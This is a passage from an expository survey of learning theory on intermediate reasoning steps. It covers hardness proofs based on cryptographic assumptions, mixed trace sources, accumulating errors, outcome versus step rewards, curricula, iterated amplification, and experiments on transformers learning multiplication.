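The difference in computing time is much larger. With traces, a polynomial-time algorithm can fit the weights, because the error it minimises is convex and so has no false minima. Doron-Arad and colleagues proved that, if learning parity with noise is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these generators without traces.

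The proof uses weights that make the generator compute a noisy parity. The generator's first steps almost always record whether at least one hidden bit is 1, whether at least two are, and so on. If three of five hidden bits are 1, these steps record 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The last step adds these values with alternating signs, and 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 gives the parity. The generator then writes this parity with a fixed probability of error. Without traces, a learner sees the noisy parity but not the counts that led to it.

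These results do not show that one algorithm can achieve both savings in full. The polynomial-time algorithm may need more than d/ε traces, and Doron-Arad and colleagues leave open whether a faster method can learn from only that many.

### Why the two savings differ

With unlimited time, a learner without traces needs no more examples than the finite-class bound, so traces can save at most that many. This bound is polynomial whenever the functions have descriptions of polynomial length.

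No such limit applies to computing time. For iterated linear thresholds, traces reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about d, but if one-way functions exist, they reduce computing time by more than any polynomial factor.

With the pseudorandom functions of Goldreich and colleagues, traces can also reduce computation far more than they reduce the number of examples. For a 100-bit key, a learner needs 7,400 labelled examples without traces and eight with them, a reduction of about 900-fold. Without traces, it may also have to test 10^30 keys. For a 200-bit key, eight traces are still enough, but a learner without them needs about 14,300 examples and may have to test 10^60 keys.

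## When do correct intermediate steps fail to help?

A trace can be correct at every step and still be useless to a learner. The theorems of Malach and of Joshi and colleagues guarantee fast learning from traces only under these conditions:

- One fixed rule, or one fixed sequence of rules, produced all the traces.
- A fast algorithm can learn each step from the input and the earlier steps.
- The learned rule is accurate enough to continue from steps that it wrote itself.
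- The trace contains a computation that leads to the answer.

### Two methods with the same answers

People often solve the same problem in different ways, so a collection of traces may mix several methods. Joshi and colleagues (2026) give the example of MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems assembled from 13 smaller sets. Some problems come with explanations in words and others with short programs, and similar questions can come with either.

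The paper models this with several generators that all give the same answer on any given input but write different traces. A hidden rule determines which generator supplies the trace for each input. The learner knows which generator wrote each training trace, so it can fit a separate predictor to each generator. But each predictor is reliable only on the kind of input its generator handled, and the learner doesn't know which predictor suits a new input.

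Linear programming can learn iterated linear thresholds from the traces of one such source, but learning them becomes hard with two. Joshi and colleagues proved that if certain lattice problems are hard or local pseudorandom generators exist, no polynomial-time algorithm learning from two sources can always do even slightly better than guessing.

The lattice proof uses two ways of decrypting Regev's cipher. In this cipher, the message depends on whether a sum S is within 1/4 of a whole number. The answer is 1 if it is and 0 otherwise, and we again assume that S lies between 0 and 3.

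The exclusion method, which Klivans and Sherstov used, checks that S is outside each of the three intervals around 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and answers 1 if every check succeeds. The inclusion method checks whether S is close to each of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and answers 1 if any check succeeds. In the table, the exclusion method has an extra check that always succeeds, so that both traces have four entries.

| S | Answer | Exclusion method | Inclusion method |
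|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The mixed entries are informative because they show which interval contains S. But suppose the exclusion method supplies the traces when the answer is 1, and the inclusion method when the answer is 0. Every trace then consists of four 1s or four 0s, and both the trace and the name of its source only repeat the answer. Anyone with the public key can therefore make such examples, so a fast learner would break the cipher.

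A threshold rule that carries out these checks might reveal more than their results. Joshi and colleagues therefore designed a simulation whose trace contains only the results of the checks, a run of zeros and the answer. With four checks, the trace has nine symbols.

If a fast algorithm could learn which source suits each input, the learner could apply the right rule and the difficulty would disappear. But in the cipher example, predicting the source is the same problem as predicting the answer.

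A learner that may submit several attempts can do better by running every fitted rule on the new input and submitting all the traces. With enough examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − ε that one of them exactly matches the trace the true source would produce, and the method takes polynomial time. Including a correct trace among several can therefore be easy even when choosing the right answer is hard. Joshi and colleagues require the whole trace to match, because two different guesses at a yes-or-no answer always include the right one. In the cipher example, this guarantee still means little, since submitting the trace with four 1s and the trace with four 0s already satisfies it.

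The obstacle is computing time, not a lack of examples. With unlimited time, a learner with traces from κ sources needs at most on the order of κd log(κT) examples, where d is the VC dimension of the generators. Without traces, it can need about dT. Mixed traces therefore save many examples when there are few sources and many steps.

### Mixtures of unknown origin

Learning can also be hard when every source covers every kind of input. Suppose each trace comes from a randomly chosen source, and the learner doesn't know which. If someone sorted the traces by source, the learner could use only those from a single source. With ten sources, it would need about ten times as many traces as with one. Joshi and colleagues proved, under the same assumptions, that without the sorting no polynomial-time algorithm learns iterated linear thresholds in every case. So no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably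 sort the traces either.

In the proof, all the sources use the inclusion method but list the checks in rotated orders. When S is 1.1, four sources write 0100, 1000, 0001 and 0010. When the answer is 0, they all write 0000. The 1 is equally likely to appear in any position, so someone without the secret number can imitate the traces by putting a 1 in a random position whenever the answer is 1. Seeing all four traces for every input would help only if the learner knew which source wrote each one. The proof needs a slowly growing number of sources, but Joshi and colleagues conjecture that two are enough.

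Some mixtures do little harm, such as traces that add the bits of a hidden parity in different orders. Suppose the three hidden bits are 1, 0 and 1. Adding them from left to right gives the running parities 1, 1, 0. Adding the second, then the third, then the first gives 0, 1, 0. Starting from 0, the running parity changes twice in both cases, because two of the hidden bits are 1. The number of changes doesn't depend on the order, so the learner can find the hidden bits by checking which input bits are correlated with that number.

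Joshi and colleagues proved that a simple method based on correlations finds the hidden subset in polynomial time. The method works even if the steps contain random errors and an adversary chooses the orders after seeing all the inputs. For a subset of k bits, their bound on the number of examples is about k times the bound for a fixed order. In their experiments, transformers also learned the parity from mixed orders.

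### Requesting traces in batches

A learner can overcome differences between sources if it chooses which inputs to ask about. In the protocol that Joshi and colleagues propose, the learner starts with inputs and answers alone, then requests traces for small batches of inputs. An adversary picks the source for each batch, possibly after seeing the request, but one source must supply all the traces in a batch.

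Their algorithm uses boosting, the technique of combining weak learners that Schapire introduced:

1. Draw a batch of inputs at random and request their traces.
2. Fit a rule to these traces and compare its answers with all the known answers. If its error is above 25%, try another batch.
3. Give more weight to the inputs that the rule got wrong, so that they are more likely to appear in the next batch.
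4. After enough rounds, combine the rules by a weighted majority vote on the answer.

We can combine the rules by vote because the sources give the same answers, even though their methods differ. In the cipher example, a batch will usually contain inputs with both answers, and when it does, some of the traces are informative whichever method the adversary picks.

With 10,000 labelled inputs, the algorithm uses up to 80 successful rounds, and with a million it uses up to 117. Batch size does not depend on the final accuracy. Reducing the error requires more labelled inputs and slightly more rounds, but not more traces from any one source.

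### A first step that stays hard

Traces can contain a step that is hard to learn, even when they all come from a single source. For example, if one step applies a pseudorandom function with a secret key, showing the result of that step does not make the function learnable. A step can also be hard for a neural network to learn even if a simple procedure would compute it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrated this with a path-finding task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Several separate paths lead away from a central node, and the network has to write the one that ends at a given goal. For example, if the paths are 5→2→8→1 and 5→7→3→4 and the goal is 4, the network sees the six edges in random order and should output 5, 7, 3, 4.

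With teacher forcing, the network is given the 7 when it predicts the next node. Only one edge leads onward from 7, so the network can find the 3 by looking up that edge. The same shortcut works for every later node, but not for the first choice, between 2 and 7. The network can make that choice by working backwards from 4 to 3 to 7, but the training data never includes this search before the choice.

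Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, another type of network, on 200,000 graphs until the networks fitted the training data. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks chose the right path no more often than chance, which is 50% for two paths and 20% for five. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, most networks followed its path to the end almost every time, whether or not that path led to the goal. Networks that learned to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal, solved the task.

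The shortcut leaves little training signal for the backward search. Once the network can predict the later nodes by looking up edges, only the first node depends on that search. If the search takes five steps and the network could use any of ten procedures at each, there are 100,000 combinations, and the loss on the first node does not fall when only some of the steps are right. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that this is consistent with Malach's theorem, because the steps needed to find the first node do not appear before it.

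Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, later confirmed that standard training failed even on graphs with nine nodes, but found that minor changes made the task learnable on small graphs. These included hiding some of the earlier nodes during training, using paths of different lengths, and sometimes giving a node partway along the path as the target. Some of the changes leave the shortcut available, so the shortcut cannot be the only cause of the failure. Frydenlund attributes the improvement to training the network on shorter parts of the backward search. None of the methods worked well as the graphs grew.

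In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next two nodes at once, though the networks still wrote one node at a time when tested. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, this method reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 training examples, while ordinary training stayed at 50%. It also did better in most settings on trees that branch at every intermediate node, where the shortcut does not work. They proved for a small case that the extra prediction trains the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the node before the goal.

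But predicting several nodes does not always work. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that it failed on graphs with five paths of length five, while training a network to predict the order of the coming nodes gave perfect accuracy. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) instead changes the training text by inserting a later node as a subgoal, which helped networks solve graphs with two paths of length ten.

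### Mistakes that accumulate

A learned rule that is accurate at each step can still fail over a long trace, because after training it has to continue from the steps it has already produced. If each step has a 1% chance of error and the errors are independent, about 37% (0.99^100) of 100-step traces are fully correct, and only about 0.004% of 1,000-step traces are.

Small improvements in accuracy at each step therefore keep traces correct for many more steps. By a formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), half of all traces are still correct after 69 steps if the error rate per step is 1%, and after 693 steps if it is 0.1%.

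The theorems avoid the problem by requiring more accuracy. Malach divides the permitted error among the steps, which works even if the errors are not independent. Joshi and colleagues (2025) count a trace as wrong if it contains any mistake, so their guarantee applies to whole traces.

Both approaches assume that the learner's class contains the true rule. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when it doesn't. They measured error by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two generators give to whole traces. If the class contains the true generator, the error bound for ordinary next-symbol training doesn't grow with trace length. Otherwise, the error can grow in proportion to the length, even if the class contains a good approximation. For example, if the best generator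 in the class has an error of 0.0001, training on 1,000-step traces may produce one with an error of around 0.1.

The data contain enough information to avoid this growth. But Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can avoid it in general, even for a simple class of linear models. With binary symbols, a polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the growth by any constant factor. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that the accumulation seen in practice may come from the architecture, the data or the training process rather than a fundamental limit of next-symbol prediction.

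In language models, one error often makes later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Most models got the first total right almost every time. But even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Putting wrong totals into the earlier conversation made later mistakes more frequent, even in larger models. Models that reasoned before each answer mostly avoided this effect. In 2025, the strongest of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. But *LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy falls quickly on long puzzles with simple steps.

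Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that if a model rarely makes mistakes at any step, a separate program might detect those mistakes and make it go back.

### Explanations that omit or misstate the computation

In the theorems, a trace records every step of a computation. A written explanation may skip some steps, which the learner then has to fill in. Suppose Alice's RSA traces show only every tenth running product. Between two entries she either included or skipped each of ten powers, so the learner has 2^10 = 1,024 combinations to test, which is easy. If the traces show only every hundredth product, a direct search has to consider 2^100 combinations for each gap.

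The positive theorems therefore apply to a shortened trace only if a fast algorithm can learn each remaining step from what is visible. Joshi and colleagues leave open which classes are still learnable when steps are missing, or when the learner sees only the beginning of each trace.

The writer of an explanation can also misstate how they found the answer. This doesn't always matter, because the theorems require only that some rule in the class can produce each written step, and finally the answer, from what comes before. If Alice finds answers by one method but always writes out another that also works, the learner can learn the written method.

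Mistakes in the written steps are more serious. For iterated linear thresholds, one wrong bit can produce an inequality that the true weights violate, and then there may be no weights that satisfy all the inequalities. Random errors do not prevent learning in the parity problem with mixed orders, but the general theorems for a single source assume error-free traces.

An explanation written to justify a known answer may not contain a usable method. Suppose Alice decrypts a ciphertext with her key, sees that the message is odd, and writes "this looks like an odd number" before giving the answer. A learner can easily get the answer from that sentence, but to write the correct sentence for a new ciphertext, it would already have to know whether the message is odd. Eve can write the same sentences for messages she chooses and encrypts with the public key, so a fast algorithm that learned from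 such explanations would break RSA.

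## Can a learner find the steps itself when only the final answer is checked?

A learner can find useful steps by itself if some of its early attempts succeed or if its training problems include easy ones. Otherwise, when only its final answers are checked, it faces the same difficulty as in end-to-end learning.

When only the final answer is checked, the learner writes its own trace for each input, ending with an answer. It receives an outcome reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest method keeps the traces that end in the right answer and trains on them as if a teacher had written them. Policy gradient methods, which are common for language models, adjust the weights so that rewarded traces become more likely. Both are forms of reinforcement learning.

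An outcome reward contains no more information than a labelled example, because anyone with the right answer can compute the reward by comparing that answer with the learner's. A polynomial-time method that learned a class from outcome rewards alone would therefore also learn it end to end. If one-way functions exist, no such method works for iterated linear thresholds.

This argument applies to a learner that starts with no knowledge of the target. Language models usually start reinforcement learning after training on a large amount of text, which may contain traces of similar computations.

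### How often a whole trace is right

Suppose a trace has 30 steps, all of which must be right, and the learner gets each step right with the same probability. The table compares a learner that is told only whether the whole trace is right with one that is told after each step whether that step is right and can retry it.

| Success rate per step | Chance that all 30 steps are right | Average number of whole traces to get one right | Average number of single steps, with a check after each |
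|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1.07 billion | 1.07 billion | 60 |
| 80% | 1 in 808 | 808 | 38 |
| 95% | 21% | 4.7 | 32 |
| 99% | 74% | 1.4 | 30 |

At 95% per step, a learner can easily collect correct traces and improve on them. At 50%, it will probably never see one.

Answers that are right by luck make this worse. If the answer is yes or no, a trace with a mistake may still end correctly about half the time. If the learner gets each step right 95% of the time, only about a third of the rewarded traces would then be correct throughout. At 50% per step, the learner would be rewarded for about half a billion flawed traces for every correct one.

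Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) proved a version of this comparison in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, for a model that writes N symbols, each chosen from k possibilities. Each input has one correct response, and the outcome reward is 1 only if the whole response matches it. The number of reward checks needed for learning can then grow as k^N, but it grows only as Nk if there is a check after each symbol. For 30 binary symbols, that is about a billion checks compared with 60, as in the table.

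The number of attempts the learner needs depends on the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning. If the base model writes the correct response with probability α, about 1/α attempts are enough to find one. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu showed that reducing the error on inputs where α is close to zero can take exponentially many outcome checks, and that no other algorithm with the same access can do much better. More labelled examples would improve the base model, but by the time α was large enough on these inputs to help, the model's error would already be close to the target.

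Their experiments on a small synthetic task showed the same pattern. On inputs where the base model almost never wrote the correct response, training with outcome rewards left its success rate at zero, while training with checks after each symbol raised it.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) gives a related lower bound on running time. The bound depends on a coverage coefficient, which measures how much rarer good responses are under the base model than under the model that training aims for. The number of samples an algorithm must draw grows with this coefficient, up to a ceiling, unless the algorithm checks nearly as many responses as exist.

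### Making rare traces common

Reinforcement learning can work quickly if the base model has already learned to write correct traces but rarely does so. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using the parity of all the input bits. Some training examples contained the running parities, while the rest gave only the answer.

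A transformer trained on 50-bit inputs, with traces in 25% of the examples, learned to write a correct trace about 25% of the time and otherwise guessed the answer directly. When it always chose the most likely next symbol, it skipped the trace and was right only half the time, even after more than 10 million training examples. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100% with a small number of further examples.

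The reason is that traces lead to the right answer almost every time, while direct guesses are right half the time. Keeping only the correct responses removes half of the guesses and almost none of the traces, so the odds of writing a trace roughly double in each round. If traces start at 1% of responses, their share rises to about 2%, 4%, 7%, 14%, 24% and 39% over six rounds.

The network starts to favor traces once they make up more than a third of the sequences. Every trace begins with the first input bit, and half of the direct guesses happen to match that bit. If traces have share p, the matching guesses have share (1 − p)/2. Traces outnumber these guesses when p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3.

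For a series of linear predictors, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the whole procedure takes polynomial time if traces are not exponentially rare in the original data. The theorem assumes a reward that checks every written step, but in the experiments a reward for only the final answer usually worked as well. One of the three training methods became unstable with the final-answer reward in some settings.

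Results were similar when small transformers learned to multiply two 5-digit numbers and 25% of the training examples included worked solutions. Accuracy stayed near zero until reinforcement learning began, then rose rapidly. But with 7-digit numbers and worked solutions in only 10% of the examples, the networks did not learn to write out the steps before reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning failed too. In all these cases, the steps came from the training data, and the rewards only made the learner use them more often.

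### Two chains and a starting point

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a learner that never sees the intermediate steps of its task. The input lists the links of two separate chains, each with n nodes, in arbitrary order, followed by a starting node. The learner must name the last node of the chain that contains the starting node.

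Suppose the chains are 3→7→1→5 and 8→2→6→4, and the starting node is 7. The direct solution is to write 1 and then 5. The learner may write any nodes along the way, but it stops as soon as it writes 5 or 4. It gets a reward of 1 for stopping at 5 and 0 for stopping at 4.

If a standard conjecture holds, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot always solve this problem in one pass. The conjecture is that constant-depth threshold circuits cannot compute everything that ordinary circuits of logarithmic depth can. If it is true, threshold circuits of constant depth cannot compute the result of composing a long sequence of permutations of five objects, and the proof converts that problem into one about chains. The same limit applies even if the transformer can write any fixed number of intermediate nodes.

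With enough steps, a single layer can solve the task by looking up the link that leads onward from the current node. A model could also wander back and forth along the correct chain, mostly backwards, and still eventually reach the right end. Both solutions earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't directly favour the shorter route.

The main theorem shows that policy gradient nevertheless finds the direct route if enough training examples start close to the end of a chain. Suppose a fraction c of the examples start within a fixed distance of the end, and the rest start at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length away. The probability of moving forward at every step then reaches at least 1 − ε after a training time proportional to n²/(cε²). The learned rule works from any starting node, including nodes at distances not seen in training.

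Training fails when every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, because the model's behaviour then stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

A simplified calculation shows why the distance matters. Suppose that at each step the untrained model jumps to a random node with probability 10% and otherwise moves forward. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, wherever it started.

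| Steps to the end | Chance of no jump | Chance of a reward | Increase if the jump rate falls to 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 1.2 percentage points |
| 50 | 0.5% | 50.3% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 200 | 7 in 10 billion | 50% | 0.0000003 percentage points |

Making fewer jumps has almost no effect on the reward when 200 steps remain, so the gradient is close to zero, but the effect is easy to detect when only three remain. The model uses the same weights at every step, so training on short problems also improves its performance on long ones.

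The proof assumes that the transformer has one layer and a simplified form of attention, that part of the transformer stays fixed during training, and that the gradients are exact. It also assumes that the untrained model already moves forward more often than backward, so it starts with a slight preference for the right step. In experiments on the same task, Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped most of these assumptions and still saw the same behaviour.

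They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, on systems of equations in which each variable depends on others. The reward depended on the final answer and on following a set format. They tested the model on problems at difficulty level 15.

| Difficulty of the training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

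Training on easier problems worked better than training on problems like those in the test. Including easy problems also helped in a separate comparison with the same number of difficulty levels and the same share of the hardest problems, but training on very easy problems alone did not work. The model trained only on hard problems still solved about half of them, so the effect is weaker than in the theorem, where the model learns nothing.

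### Does the order of the problems matter?

These results suggest using a curriculum, which is training that starts with easy problems and moves on to harder ones. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, calculated how many attempts a curriculum can save. If a task has L stages and finding each new stage takes C attempts, learning them one at a time takes about L · C attempts, while learning them all at once takes about C^L.

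If a parity depends on five hidden bits among 30, a learner that picks each one at random from the 30 input bits gets all five right about once in 24 million attempts. If it can confirm each bit before looking for the next, it needs about 150 attempts in total.

But someone has to provide the rewards for the intermediate stages. To confirm the first two hidden bits, the learner needs their parity, which is an entry in the trace. So this kind of curriculum gives the learner the trace one entry at a time, much as Rivest and Sloan's lessons do. The learner needs less help with the short problems in the two-chain task, because their final answers can be checked as usual.

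Another kind of curriculum shows the learner most of a correct trace and asks it to complete the trace, then gradually shows less. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) tests this on a chain of parities in which each entry depends on the one before. With a limited number of examples, the method learned the task where ordinary training on traces followed by reinforcement learning failed, though it still requires correct traces.

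The order of training problems may not matter if easy ones are present throughout. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) compared several curricula with random mixtures of the same arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles, and found no curriculum consistently better. For example, they trained Llama 3.2 1B with outcome rewards on problems that need one to five steps of inference. On problems that need ten steps, its accuracy rose from 5% to 60% with random mixing and to 63% with an easy-to-hard curriculum.

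This is consistent with the Qwen results, where mixing problems of different difficulty was enough. Mordig and colleagues varied only the order of the problems and kept the easy ones, so their experiments don't show that easy problems are unnecessary.

### When outcome rewards contain enough information

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) seems to contradict these difficulties. It proves that if the recorded traces cover the possible steps well enough, a learner that sees only a total score for each trace (outcome supervision) needs at most polynomially more traces, as a function of trace length, than one that sees a score for each step (process supervision).

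Coverage compares how often two sets of traces reach the same situation and take the same action there. If a good learner would take some action in half of its traces, and 5% of the recorded traces include it, the ratio is 10. The coverage coefficient is the largest such ratio over all situations and actions. In the theorem, the number of traces needed is proportional to this coefficient and to the cube of the number of steps.

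Suppose people walk through 30 rooms, each with two doors that both lead to the next room. One door in each room is worth a point. The learner sees which doors each person chose and their total points, but not which doors earned them. If people choose at random, they use each door half the time, so the coefficient is 2. Only one person in a billion chooses the door worth a point in every room, but the learner doesn't need to see that person. Each total gives a linear equation in the unknown values of the doors, and about 40 walks are almost certainly enough to find the ones worth a point.

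If the person instead scores a point at the end only when every door was right, the score is no longer a sum of separate values for the doors. It can be written as a sum only if each situation includes whether the person has already made a mistake. A perfect walker always reaches the last room without a mistake, while a random walker does so once in about 540 million walks. Including the last choice brings the coefficient to about a billion, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

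Language models usually resemble the second case. When a model chooses its next symbol, its situation includes all the text so far, so a good situation late in a trace is as rare as the entire trace leading to it. Jia and colleagues note that, at the level of single symbols, covering each situation is essentially the same as covering whole traces.

The theorem also concerns the number of examples needed, not computing time. By the finite-class bound, the answers to long problems in the two-chain task contain enough information to identify the rule. Policy gradient fails to extract it because of a limitation in the training method. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of step rewards probably comes from the limits of algorithms.

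Their comparison also uses recorded traces, and if none of these is correct, scores for the steps may not help much either. The large savings proved by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu come from checking steps while writing the trace and retrying any that are wrong.

A follow-up paper, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), extended the result to learners that collect their own traces. Its algorithm needs a polynomial number of traces when a related measure of coverage is small. But the paper also gives examples of problems, with only two steps and d unknown parameters, that require far more traces when the learner sees only the total reward. With a reward after each step, about d²/ε² traces are enough to come within ε of the best possible reward. With only the total, the number needed grows exponentially with d.

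### Rewarding the steps in practice

*Let's Verify Step by Step* is an early large-scale comparison of the two kinds of supervision. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained reward models, networks that score written solutions. They used GPT-4 to write many solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested how often the highest-scoring solution had the right answer.

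People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. A reward model trained on these labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems and outperformed a model trained only on whether the final answers were right. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the model trained on steps scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

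The two large reward models used different training sets, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using the large step-trained model in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results at every training-set size. Part of the advantage arose because checking only the final answer counts a solution as correct even when it reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Step labels still did better than whole-solution labels from the large model, which rejected many of these faulty solutions.

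The study did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so it only compared ways of choosing among them. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found that both kinds of supervision gave similar results on grade-school problems.

Human labels are expensive, but a learner can estimate the value of a step from outcome rewards. It completes an unfinished trace many times and counts how often the answer is right. If the success rate is 20% before a step and 60% after it, the step's score, called its advantage, is 40 percentage points. Jia and colleagues proved that maximising the total advantage also maximises the original reward. Scoring each step by the success rate after it, without subtracting the rate before, can lead to worse behaviour.

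This method has the same problem with rare successes. In the 30-step example with a 50% success rate per step, a correct first step doubles the chance of success, but only from one in a billion to two in a billion. The learner would need billions of attempts to notice the difference.

Estimated step scores can also mislead the learner, whereas the theorems assume that every step check is right. *PRPO* (2026) reports that a language model's performance can collapse early if it is trained only on step scores from a learned reward model, and proposes combining those scores with outcome rewards. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) instead uses subproblems whose answers can be checked, so that a learner can get credit for part of a solution.

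### Getting the steps by splitting questions

All these methods need a person or program that can recognise a right answer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called iterated amplification for questions where neither can. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, the learner answers those, and the person combines the results. The learner then trains on the combined answer.

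One of their tasks is to find where an object x ends up after a rearrangement σ of 64 objects is applied k times, for k up to 63. For k = 10, the person first asks where x ends up after five applications, then asks where that object ends up after another five. For k = 1, the person can read the answer directly from the description of σ.

At first, the learner answers at random, so the only reliable answers are to questions that need no help from it. Once it has learned to answer those, it can answer the parts of slightly harder questions, and these answers are combined to make its next training examples. A second network learns to imitate the person who splits the questions, so the person has to split only a small share of them.

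Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks of this kind, including finding the shortest path in a graph. A fixed program, rather than a person, split the questions. The learner solved the tasks with at most a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on correct answers, and needed about twice the computation per question. The program had to split 6,000 to 24,000 questions per task, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. Both methods also needed a curriculum of smaller problems to learn in a reasonable time.

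The trained network answers directly, without writing out the subquestions, so the method also internalises the steps. Its answers are only as good as the earlier answers they depend on. In the task with σ, accuracy was slightly lower for questions that needed more rounds of splitting, because several answers had to be right at once.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split realistic questions this way. The method also requires someone who knows how to divide the problem, even if they could not solve it alone.

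## Does the same gap appear when language models learn practical tasks?

Language models usually learn practical tasks better when their training examples include intermediate steps. In several experiments, however, researchers got most of this improvement without intermediate steps, for example by adding data or starting with easier problems. These experiments cannot confirm the hardness theorems, because they test only a few training methods and problem sizes. If one method fails on a task and another succeeds, the failure was due to the method rather than the task.

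### Multiplication with worked steps

In 2023, Malach trained a network with 775 million weights and no attention to multiply two four-digit numbers. Each training example included every step of the long multiplication. On new pairs of numbers, the network got 96.9% of the products exactly right. Malach's paper also lists a figure of 5.3% for GPT-4, taken from earlier work by Liu and Low.

The two figures do not show how much the steps contributed, because almost everything else about the models and their training differed too. GPT-4 was a general-purpose model, while Malach's network was trained only on multiplication, with 100 million sequences. Malach's network also used single symbols for pairs of digits, such as 3×5, which made the single-digit products easy to learn. Malach does not report a controlled comparison, which would train the same network on the same problems without the steps.

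The steps alone were not enough either. A transformer with 70 million weights, trained with the same steps and symbols, got only 72% of individual digits right, compared with 99.5% for the network without attention. Malach suggests that a larger transformer might do better with much more computation.

The GPT-4 figure is also out of date. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, note that some recent commercial models solve multi-digit multiplication, although they may use tools.

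Wies and colleagues cite a comparison of two models of the same kind, trained to do addition, that differed only in whether their training included intermediate calculations. The model trained with them added eight-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, while the one trained without them reached about 35%.

### Why training on products alone fails

Bai and colleagues ran the controlled comparison for multiplication. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. During testing, none of the networks in the table writes any steps before its answer.

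| Training | Products exactly right |
|---|---|
| Answers only | About 1% |
| Worked steps, with more of them missing in each round | 100% |
| Answers, plus an extra target for each digit | 99% |

A network with 12 layers did no better than the small one when it trained on answers alone. Training for 60 rounds instead of 13 did not help either.

The reason becomes clearer when we multiply column by column, from the right. For each digit of the answer, we add the products of digits that belong in that column, plus the carry from the previous column. The last digit of this sum is the answer's digit, and the remaining digits form the next carry. The table shows this for 6,214 × 7,131 = 44,312,034.

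| Digit of the answer, from the right | Products in the column | Running value | Digit | Did the network learn this position from answers alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 2nd | 2 | 13 | 3 | Yes |
| 3rd | 3 | 10 | 0 | Yes, but later |
| 4th | 4 | 42 | 2 | No |
| 5th | 3 | 31 | 1 | No |
| 6th | 2 | 23 | 3 | No |
| 7th | 1 | 44 | 4 | No |
| 8th | 0 | 4 | 4 | Yes |

The fourth digit depends on four products in its own column, which add up to 41 (28 + 1 + 6 + 6), and on six more through the carry. Knowing only some of these products reveals little about the last digit of their sum, much as knowing only some of the hidden bits reveals nothing about their parity. The eighth digit is easier, probably because the leading digits of the two numbers almost determine it.

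*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports a similar pattern for multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit. Transformers learned the digits of the answer partly independently of one another, and they learned some subtasks later than others.

The extra target in Bai and colleagues' third method is the running value. For the fourth digit, the network has to predict 42 as well as 2. The training error for this target is the squared difference from 42, so a network that accounts for only some of the products still gets closer to the target. This probably explains why gradient descent makes progress with the extra target and gets stuck without it.

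Bai and colleagues also examined the network trained on disappearing steps. Its first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier positions, and its second layer collects the results needed for each digit of the answer. A linear formula could recover the running values much more accurately from this network's internal state than from that of the network trained on answers alone.

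These experiments show that one training method failed. The successful networks had the same two layers, so two layers are enough to compute the products. The hardness theorems do not apply to this task, because multiplication is a single known function.

Worked steps can also fail if they leave one step too large. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, small models trained on written steps scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication. The 2026 paper gives the example of 983 × 43. The model correctly found all six partial products:

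36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9.

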